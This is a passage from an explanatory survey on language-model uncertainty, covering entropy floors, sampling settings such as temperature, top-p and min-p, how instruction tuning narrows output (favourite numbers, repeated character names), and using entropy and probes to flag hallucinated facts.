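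The resulting texts were grammatical and fluent but had little connection to the real world. Their perplexity rose steadily with model size, even in models that had not helped write them, and the same held in another family, GPT-Neo. Early in training, all of the OPT models assigned these texts increasing probability. The larger models later made them less probable again, but the smallest did not. This resembles what Zucchet and colleagues saw with invented biographies, where models learned the format long before the particulars.

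These texts provide less evidence about facts than Xia and colleagues' word for them, "hallucinating", might suggest. One example, "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great", is odd but not false. The texts show that small models learn grammar before they learn what makes sense, and factual knowledge is only part of that.

In the comparison with human reading times, increasing model size lowered surprisal much more at names than at words like "can" and "should". This suggests that much of the surprisal at names comes from missing knowledge, since a larger model should not reduce surprisal from open choices so much.

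### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the best public record of how far scale and better training have reduced total surprisal. It covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Their log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, or from 1.43 to less than 1.15 bits per token. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a decline of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. The figures are averages, so they don't show which tokens improved. A fall of 0.27 bits per token could mean 0.27 bits at every token, or 2.7 bits at one token in ten and no change at the rest.

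The figures are comparable only if every model split the code into the same tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the chart may not correct for this. It also points out the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

The recent acceleration has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would explain the sharp bend even if the underlying research advanced at a steady pace. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve of falling loss for Anthropic's models.

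These curves don't show how much further the loss can fall. Nobody knows the source entropy of OpenAI's code, so the remaining 1.15 bits or so could be mostly open choice, such as how programmers name variables or word their comments, or mostly things a better model could predict.

### Estimating the floor token by token

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, tried to estimate this floor separately for each position. They compared models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data, and found that average entropy on Wikipedia text fell as the models grew. They fitted a curve to the decline and extended it to a model of infinite size. The entropy where the curve levels off, which they call the asymptotic entropy, is their estimate of the open choice. The residual entropy, or the model's entropy minus this floor, is their estimate of the missing knowledge.

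They contrast two positions where a model may be equally uncertain, one just before the name of a film's screenwriter and the other where a new sentence could begin in many ways. The entropies below are invented values from a simple version of their curve, in which entropy is a floor plus a term that shrinks with size.

| Model | Screenwriter's name (bits) | Start of a new sentence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
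| Smallest | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Second | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Third | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Largest | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Estimated floor | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Residual entropy of the largest model | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The largest model has the same entropy in both places, but the trends are quite different. A floor of 1 bit is reasonable for a film with two credited writers, because either could come first. A better model would not have the other 2 bits of uncertainty.

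Running a whole family of models on every text would be slow, and the fitted curves would be noisy because a larger model sometimes has higher entropy than a smaller one at a given position. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 70 million parameters, to predict the shape of the curve from the text. This model tends to predict similar curves for similar contexts, which smooths out the noise.

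They used the result to control sampling. In top-p sampling, the program considers only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$, and discards the rest. Usually $p$ is the same at every position. Chang and colleagues set it with the formula

$$p = e^{-d/T}$$

where $d$ is the residual entropy and $T$ is a constant that the user chooses. With $T = 2$ and the invented numbers above, the program would keep the top 37% of the probability at the screenwriter's name and the top 90% at the start of the sentence. It would therefore avoid unlikely names but still allow unusual openings.

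Chang and colleagues tested this on Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. The model continued thousands of true and false sentences, and an automatic check compared its output with Wikipedia. The text was more factual and more varied than with a fixed $p$, and human judges preferred it. This shows that the estimate is useful for sampling, but not that the estimated floor is accurate. Chang and colleagues point out that the small model can't store how many screenwriters each film has. But it can learn that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low before a specific entity, and in their experiments this was enough.

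The method also relies on the trend across model sizes, so it has the same weakness as labels from a single large model. If no model in the family has learned a birth date, the curve is flat and the estimated floor is high, as if the date were an open choice. The curve also looks the same whether a larger model has learned the right answer or a wrong one.

### Whether the distinction depends on the frame

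Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) object in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that no uncertainty is inherently missing knowledge or open choice. Someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. The distinction is clear only within a particular model of the situation, and changing that model can reclassify the same uncertainty.

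The year in the short story, for example, is an open choice to someone who has read only the opening sentence, but a fact to someone who has the author's notes. The cross-entropy identity also depends on what is already known, because the source's probabilities change with the preceding text.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose to define missing knowledge as whatever uncertainty an available experiment can reduce. By an experiment they mean any observation, such as looking up a document or asking the user a question. If $Y$ is the answer, $x$ the question and $C$ the extra information, the reducible part is the expected drop in entropy once $C$ is known:

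$$I = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{C}\,[H(Y \mid x, C)]$$

Suppose there were only two Treaties of Lisbon, signed in 1871 and 1893, and a user asked when the Treaty of Lisbon was signed. A model that knew about both would give each year a probability of one half, so the entropy would be 1 bit. Once the user explained which treaty they meant, the entropy would fall to zero, a gain of 1 bit. More training would not help, because the model already has both facts. A larger model would be just as unsure, so the rule that Ahdritz and colleagues use would label this an open choice, although one question to the user would settle it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method by Hou and colleagues, which classifies this kind of ambiguity as irreducible and then reduces it by asking for clarification.

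The objection is sound, but the labels can still be useful if anyone who uses them specifies what could reduce the uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues do this by defining their labels relative to a larger model that reads the same text. Their results are therefore informative about what a larger model can fix, but much less so about what a search engine or a question to the user can fix.

The proposal is a framework, not a measurement, and it has a gap for confident factual errors. The expected drop in entropy depends on the model's own probabilities. The model that gives 95% to 1871 for a treaty of 1872 has an entropy of only 0.29 bits if the other 5% is on the right year. No experiment can be expected to remove more than that, so there is almost no uncertainty to classify, even though the model is missing a fact and looking up the date would change its answer.

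## How sampling and tuning change the uncertainty in generated text

In an invented example, a base model is writing about an obscure treaty and has reached "The treaty was signed in Lisbon in". Each year is one token, and the model assigns a probability of 30% to 1871, 25% to 1872, 15% to 1870, 10% to 1869, 8% to 1873, 6% to 1868, 4% to 1874 and 2% to 1881. The entropy of this distribution is 2.60 bits, about the same as a choice among six equally likely years.

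The program then draws one token at random. If it draws 1872, the text reads "The treaty was signed in Lisbon in 1872", just as it would if the model had given 1872 a probability of 99.9%. Nothing in the sentence shows that 1871 was more probable or that six other years were possible. Someone with access to the model could feed the text back in and recover the 25% probability it gave 1872, but a reader who has only the text can't. A second run from the same prompt would produce the same year as the first only about one time in five.

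Once the model has generated 1872, the year is part of the context for everything after it. If the article later mentions "the 1872 treaty", the year has almost no surprisal, because the model can copy it. If the next paragraph begins "Fourteen years later, in", the obvious continuation is 1886. One uncertain draw has now produced three definite statements, whose agreement makes the account look better supported than it is.

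### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

Programs often reshape the distribution before they draw from it. The four common methods work as follows:

- Temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing.
- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches $p$.
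- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the favourite's.

The last three also rescale whatever is left. Here is what each does to the treaty's year, in per cent:

| Year | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 30 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| 1872 | 25 | 31.7 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 31.3 |
| 1870 | 15 | 11.4 | 21.4 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
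| 1869 | 10 | 5.1 | 0 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| 1873 | 8 | 3.2 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 1868 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 1874 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.60 | 1.96 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 1.88 |
| Chance of a correct year | 20 | 24 | 25 | 21 | 23 |

Top-p keeps six years because the five most likely add up to only 88%. Min-p sets its cutoff at 0.3 times 30%, or 9%, so it keeps 1869 and drops 1873. The methods differ more on other distributions. If the most likely year had 95%, top-k would still keep two unlikely years, while top-p and min-p would keep only the first. If thousands of dates were equally likely, top-k would keep an arbitrary three and min-p would keep them all.

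The last row assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, so a year it gives 30% is correct 30% of the time. The chance of printing the correct year is the average of the original probabilities, weighted by how often the program prints each year. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, here 30%, so reshaping the probabilities can't raise the chance above that. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reaches this limit. It prints 1871 on every run, and that answer still has a 70% chance of being wrong.

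Cutting off unlikely tokens makes the output more regular. It excludes 1881 and, in ordinary prose, the occasional word that would spoil a sentence. But all four methods only rescale or delete probabilities that the model has already produced, regardless of which year is right. If the treaty dates from 1873, top-k and min-p have removed the correct answer.

The calculation is more complicated with real tokenizers. Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick numbers, that temperature acts on each token separately, so it can't be applied to the probability of a whole number. Suppose the tokenizer splits each year into its first three digits and its last digit. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of printing 1871 would be 47.3%, instead of the 45.7% we get by applying temperature to whole years, and the probability of printing 1869 would be 2.7% instead of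 5.1%. The probability of 1869 falls further because its first token, "186", is much less probable than "187", and the lower temperature widens that gap before the program picks the last digit.

### Less randomness late in the sentence

Random sampling can produce wrong years, so a program could sample less randomly where facts tend to appear. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They reasoned that almost anything can begin a sentence without making it false, but the later words have to fit what is already there. In their example, a model made up the sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which contains no error until the word "Lutheran".

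Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is top-p with a $p$ that shrinks as the sentence goes on:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ shrinks, and $\omega$ is a floor. After each full stop, $p$ returns to its starting value. With a starting $p$ of 0.9, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the first token gets 0.9, the fifth 0.59, and the twelfth and later ones 0.3.

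In the treaty sentence, the year is the eighth token, so $p$ is 0.43 and only 1871 and 1872 remain as candidates. The rule depends only on the token's position. If the sentence had begun "In 1871, the treaty", the year would have been the second token, $p$ would have been 0.81, and five candidate years would have remained.

Lee and colleagues gave models the openings of true and false statements and let them continue. They counted a named entity (a person, place, date or similar item) as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. That is a harsh measure, since a true detail may be missing from one article, but it agreed fairly well with an expert's fact-checking. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters after true openings:

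| Method | Named-entity errors | Variety of wording | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The method made nearly as few errors as greedy decoding and was much less repetitive. But its output was less varied than with ordinary top-p, and four in ten of the entities it generated still counted as errors. A model with 530 billion parameters had an error rate of 33.3% with top-p and 20.9% with greedy decoding. Even with greedy decoding, it credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

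Further training reduced errors more than changes to sampling could. Extra training on plain Wikipedia text hardly changed the smaller model's error rate, but training with the article's title in front of each sentence cut it from 42.1% to 27.6% with the same sampling rule. A sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" teaches a model little about Barack Obama if the passage no longer includes his name. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' results with invented biographies.

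Later methods used more information than a token's position. REAL sampling set $p$ from an estimate of missing knowledge. DoLa takes provisional predictions from one of the model's earlier layers and favours the tokens whose probability rises most between that layer and the last. Unlike truncation, this can move the second-ranked answer into first place.

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended DoLa in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. They projected the trend in a few tokens' probabilities beyond the final layer and used entropy to choose the earlier layer. On one measure of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 25.6 with ordinary decoding, 32.2 with DoLa and 36.1 with the extension. The 33-billion-parameter model's score on that measure fell from 31.7 to 30.5 with DoLa and 29.9 with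 the extension, although its scores on the test's two other multiple-choice measures rose. The model's layers therefore contain some usable information that is missing from its final probabilities, but how much of it a decoding method can extract varies.

A dependable way to supply a fact the model never learned, such as a year, is to put a document containing it in the context. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) computes the next-token distribution both with and without a relevant document.

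### Entropy calibration

How random should a model's writing be? One standard is human text. A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy on text it writes itself equals its cross-entropy on text by people:

$$\text{calibration error} = H(q) - H(p, q)$$

Braverman and colleagues introduced this definition in 2020. When the error is positive, the output is too random and tends to become incoherent, and when it is negative, the output tends to repeat itself. Because the definition compares averages, a model could have too little uncertainty about dates and too much about adjectives and still count as calibrated.

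Cao and colleagues measured the error for 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on prose and code. The models become less well calibrated as they generate text, because of the rise in entropy described earlier.

On prose, the drift barely shrinks as models get larger. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the error is proportional to model size raised to some exponent. For the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponent on prose was about 0, so size made no difference. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 it was about −0.13, which means that a model ten times as large has an error only 26% smaller. The error fell faster on code, where the newer families' exponent was about −0.35, so a model ten times as large has an error 55% smaller.

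To explain the difference, Cao and colleagues propose a toy model. Suppose a program generates tokens in proportion to how often it saw them in training, and "derails" into near-random output as soon as it produces one that it saw only once. The chance of derailing at each step is then the share of training tokens that occur exactly once, the same quantity that limits a base model's accuracy on birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' bound. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, this share shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as

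$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0, and a bigger sample keeps turning up new rare words. In the code tested, $\alpha$ was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The predictions match the measurements well for such a crude model. However, three sets of text are too few to establish the relationship, and the training data for three of the four model families is secret.

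A small error per token also guarantees little about a long text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives an upper limit on the total gap between a model's entropy and its cross-entropy. For a given divergence from human text, this limit grows roughly as the text's length to the power of 1.5, so the gap allowed per token also grows with length.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found in *LLM Probability Concentration* that models, including base models, usually became more certain as they wrote, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. But they sampled with top-p at 0.9 and calculated entropy only over the tokens it kept, whereas Cao and colleagues used the full distribution. Top-p removes the kind of rare token that Cao and colleagues blame for the drift. This may explain most of the difference, though the tasks also differed.

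Yang and colleagues also tested whether the narrowing comes from the model's own text. They replaced the first part of the context with random tokens and let the model continue. Its uncertainty jumped, then fell again as more of its own text accumulated. The same fall occurred when the prompt was random characters, so the text doesn't have to be meaningful for the model's uncertainty to fall.

Lowering the temperature corrects a model whose entropy is too high, but it can also raise the cross-entropy. In the treaty example, if writers give the eight years in the proportions the model assigns them, entropy and cross-entropy are both 2.60 bits at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the entropy falls to 1.96 bits and the cross-entropy rises to 2.85, because the model now gives too little probability to the years that writers choose less often. With top-k, the cross-entropy is infinite because some writers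 choose a year that the program has ruled out.

Cao and colleagues observed this trade-off in real models at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had the same two effects, and the entropy of the largest tuned models is now too low. The change grew with model size in Qwen2.5, but not in every model family.

They also prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure looks ahead, lowering the probability of a token if the text that would follow it has high entropy, instead of trimming each step by itself. It requires far too much computation to be practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

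### What tuning does to the model's own distribution

Tuning changes the probabilities a model computes, whereas sampling settings adjust them afterward. A tuned model can therefore give one word nearly all the probability before sampling settings rule out any others.

Yang and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a branching factor, which is perplexity measured on the model's own output. Tuning usually cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of some answers it fell from about 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.3. In one series of saved models that wrote stories, the base model had a branching factor of 4.05. Training on example answers lowered it to 2.35, and training on people's preferences between answers then lowered it to 2.17. In other models, the second stage lowered it more than the first.

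A few words may produce much of this effect. Yang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter base model write answers, with a small tuned model supplying one word whenever the base model's top prediction had a low probability. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Yang and colleagues conclude that low-branching paths already exist in the base model and that tuning steers it onto them with stock openings such as "Sure".

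If a model has few likely next words to choose from, the sampling settings should matter less. On science and mathematics questions, moving from cautious to unrestricted sampling cut the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Smaller models are less stable. The same change cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.0% to 50.5%.

Tuning makes whole answers more alike too. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten answers to each. When answers with similar wording are grouped together, the base model averages 9.26 groups per question and the tuned one 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after. Because the grouping relies on shared word pairs, answers that state the same fact in different words can fall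 into separate groups, so part of the change is in phrasing.

The evidence from ordinary prose is weaker. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) estimated the entropy of essays by 18 models at 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 for written American English. The samples were too small for its method, which counts short character sequences, and some estimates came out below zero, which is impossible for an entropy.

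None of these studies measured names or dates separately, so it isn't clear how much of a tuned model's added certainty applies to factual words. They do show that certainty can rise without any new information about the world.

### Favourite numbers

The clearest examples come from questions with no factual answer. Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and $N$ and calculated the exact probability of each possible answer, which avoided sampling error. For numbers from 1 to 30, tuning made the answers less evenly spread in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, which were all small enough to run on a desktop computer.

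The most extreme case was Gemma-3-4b. The base model gave 17 a probability of about 3%, close to that of a uniform choice, while the tuned model gave it 99.96%. The entropy of the choice fell from 4.83 bits, close to the maximum of 4.91, to about 0.005. The tuned model gives 17 about as much probability as a model could give the correct capital of France, even though 17 is no better an answer than 16.

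Suppose a fair 30-sided die produced the numbers. The base model's average surprisal would be close to 4.9 bits, the lowest possible. If the tuned model spreads its remaining 0.04% evenly over the other 29 numbers, its average would be about 15.6 bits. Tuning has lowered the model's entropy and raised its cross-entropy, as Cao and colleagues found on ordinary text, but the changes here are much larger. In the cross-entropy identity, the die's entropy is unchanged, and the increase comes from the tuned model's divergence from the die.

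The unevenness was mostly in the models' probabilities already, and top-p sampling at 0.95 added little to it. A high temperature doesn't remove it. Under the same assumption about the other 29 numbers, and treating each number as a single choice, Gemma would still answer 17 about 90% of the time at a temperature of 2. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports a similar bias in commercial models. When choosing a number from 1 to 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini favoured 47, 57, 42 and 73, even at very high temperatures.

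The favoured number depends on the model. In Ansari's pairs of base and tuned models, the probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten pairs and fell in five. Qwen3-1.7B went from favouring 17 to giving 15 a probability of 99.3%. Most tuned models avoid the first and last numbers in the range. They also avoid multiples of ten, which the base models did not. Between 1 and 10, the tuned models usually chose 7, which is also the most popular choice among people. In four older surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9 said 7.

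The prompt also affects the probabilities. Ansari found that Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of more than 95%, whereas Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used different wording and found the same model split between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%). Huang and Liu also asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40. It gave 17 in 2% of replies, and in 77% after they set a single neuron to zero. All these answers were valid, and the preference for one over another is a by-product of how the network processes a particular prompt.

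### Stock characters

No name for an invented character is more correct than another, and novelists use a huge range of names, so a character's name should be one of the most uncertain words in a story. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) analyzes 20,000 stories that four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote from five simple prompts such as "Write a story." Eleven words were so common that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one. "Elias" was in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. More than half had a lighthouse. The paper lists kinds of place, such as lighthouses and villages, but doesn't show whether models also reuse the same few cities.

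"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so models don't get these names by copying how often people use them. Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's public training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the data for its later training stages contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. They suggest that training steers models away from stories with copyrighted characters or adult content and toward the few bland ones left, but they haven't tested this.

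The repetition is hard to notice in a single story, where Elias is a perfectly good name, but it shows up across many. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories have the same name, the same calculation that gave one in five for the treaty's year. With no special instructions, the chance averaged 7.3%. On average, more than a fifth of a model's characters had its most common name. Real-world popularity doesn't fully explain this. In French, Léo was the most common name both in the stories and among newborns, but 16.6% of the characters had it, compared with 0.7% of the babies.

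Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and it slightly increased the repetition in 13 of the 20. Models that reasoned before writing did no better than those that didn't. Banning each model's 20 favourite names cut the repetition but produced new favourites, such as Hemlock for one Gemma model. With the ban, the share of English names that appear in the US register of real first names fell from 52.2% to 20.2%.

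Mozo Quesada and colleagues did better by having a separate program make the final choice. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names. The program counts the names in all the stories so far and rejects any set that includes an overused one. The chance of a match fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, and 43.7% of the English names were in the register. The model couldn't have done this by itself because it writes each story in a separate conversation and has no record of the names it used in the others.

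## How well uncertainty marks factual errors

When a model spreads its probability over eight possible years and prints one of them, as in the treaty example, the year is more likely to be wrong than right. This suggests that flagging every name, date or number where the model was unsure could find errors without looking anything up. Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early version of this method in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). A program finds the high-entropy words in one model's text, and a second model that hallucinates less replaces them.

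Using spikes in a model's uncertainty to flag factual errors can go wrong in two ways. It can flag correct words, because uncertainty also spikes where many different words would fit, and it can miss errors the model makes confidently. How useful the flags are depends on how common both cases are in real text.

### Checking the details in long answers

The most direct test is by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked instruction-tuned models for long answers on factual topics, including biographies, court cases and scientific subjects. Each prompt also asked for as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more details, and more errors, than ordinary ones.

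Anthropic's model Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities (people, organisations, places, dates, citations) in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true detail counts as an error if it is too obscure for the search to confirm.

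The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A person looked up 50 of the entities and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The model caught 729 of these errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed.

They then used the labels to compare several ways of scoring an entity. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, which suits dates, because only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. Mathematics has no entities, so the score there is the highest of any token in the answer. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a hallucinated entity scores higher than a supported one. The first number in each cell is for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the second is for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

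| Text | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.88 |

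The linear probe, like those of Ahdritz and colleagues, reads the model's hidden state, here near the last layer. The probe with adapters also adds small sets of trained weights to the model, which slightly changes the model's output. Semantic entropy, explained below, compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

Token entropy detects factual errors well on short trivia, and for the smaller model it beats the linear probe. On long answers it is much weaker, and the probes do far better.

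Noise in the labels makes the size of that lead uncertain. If the labelling model made random mistakes at the rates found with the planted errors, even a detector that was always right would get an AUC of at most about 0.82 against these labels, whatever the share of wrong entities. The probes score higher, so either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the planted errors, or the probes have learned patterns in the labelling model's mistakes, such as which kinds of entity a web search fails to confirm. Entropy isn't trained on the labels, so it couldn't learn those patterns. I don't think this explains most of the gap, though, because the 70-billion-parameter model's linear probe also beats entropy on mathematics, where checking an answer doesn't require a web search.

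### What a flag is worth

An AUC doesn't tell you how likely a flagged date is to be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also report the share of hallucinated entities that each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. To turn that into odds, suppose that an answer has 1,000 details and 200 of them are wrong. (The 20% is invented. The catch rates are those of the 70-billion model.)

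| Method and text | Wrong details flagged | Right details flagged | Flagged details that are wrong | Unflagged details that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, long answers | 61 | 80 | 43% | 16% |
| Linear probe, long answers | 129 | 80 | 62% | 9% |
| Probe with adapters, long answers | 145 | 80 | 64% | 7% |
| Token entropy, trivia | 110 | 80 | 58% | 11% |

In long answers, 20% of details are wrong overall, compared with 43% of those with high entropy, so most high-entropy details are still right. Low entropy is an even weaker signal, since 16% of low-entropy details are still wrong.

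Even the best probes miss more than a quarter of the errors at this setting. When the researchers used a probe to make the 70-billion-parameter model stop and decline to answer on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the answers it still gave were more often right. But reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, a loss they consider too large for practical use.

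### Why long text is harder

A model's uncertainty is easier to interpret in a short answer to a trivia question than in a biography. If the question is who wrote a book, the first word of a short reply is nearly always a name, so the model's uncertainty there is about the author. In a biography, the model is also choosing what to mention next and how to phrase it, so its uncertainty may not be about a fact.

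Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, split this uncertainty into three kinds:

1. Which claim comes next. After "She graduated in", the model could give a year or a field of study.
2. Which words express it. "Art" and "painting" may serve equally well.
3. Which value is right, such as 1985 or 1986.

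Only the third has anything to do with truth, but token entropy adds all three together.

Another difficulty is that many errors misstate a relation between real things. Suppose a model writes that a minister signed a treaty, when the minister existed but did not sign it. The entropy may well spike at the minister's name, but a labeller who checks only whether the name belongs to a real person will mark it as supported, and the spike will count as a false alarm. Obeso and colleagues call this the main limit of checking entities one at a time. Their labelling model sometimes got around it by marking a whole phrase as wrong.

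In long answers, errors can also build on each other. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long answers to the prompts that Obeso and colleagues had compiled, then checked the claims against the web. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. In the models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, and this ratio rose with model size.

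Errors that followed other errors were harder to detect from the model's probabilities alone. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.37 to 0.24 bits. The four models made 10,900 of these follow-on errors and 2,858 first errors, and the ratio fell from about six to one in the smallest model to about two to one in the largest. The treaty example showed the same pattern, with one uncertain year leading to later dates with little uncertainty.

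### Comparing answers by meaning

Researchers have tried to remove the uncertainty that has nothing to do with facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do it by comparing whole answers:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, makes this decision.
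3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over the wordings.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when the treaty was signed. In one case, four answers read "1871", three "In 1871" and three "It was signed in 1871". In another, five answers give 1871, three give 1872 and two give 1870. The entropy over distinct wordings is about 1.6 bits in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Grouping answers with the same meaning lowers the entropy to zero in the first case and leaves it at 1.5 in the second.

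Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The grouping can also go wrong, for example with dates. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program treated these as different answers, so it flagged a correct reply.

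For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This method worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, but it requires many extra model runs for every sentence.

On the long answers in the table above, semantic entropy does no better than token entropy, and on trivia it does slightly worse. I think the reason is the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with an entropy that covered the wording of a whole sentence. Obeso and colleagues measured token entropy only inside the entity, where the wording varies less, so grouping answers by meaning had less variation to remove.

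Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, found a similar result on short questions. They took three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the entropy of the first token of the answer itself. This entropy had an average AUC of 0.820, against 0.793 for the share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning with the main one. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so the two measures performed about equally. Measuring first-token entropy takes one run of the model instead of eleven. Gabriel and Wang tested only short English answers and don't expect the method to catch confident falsehoods.

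### Counting only the alternatives that contradict

Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, claim-conditioned probability, needs no extra samples from the model. For each word, it takes the ten most probable alternatives and asks a small model how the sentence would change with each one. An alternative can mean the same, contradict the original, or make a different kind of claim. The method ignores the last group:

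$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same or a contradicting meaning}}$$

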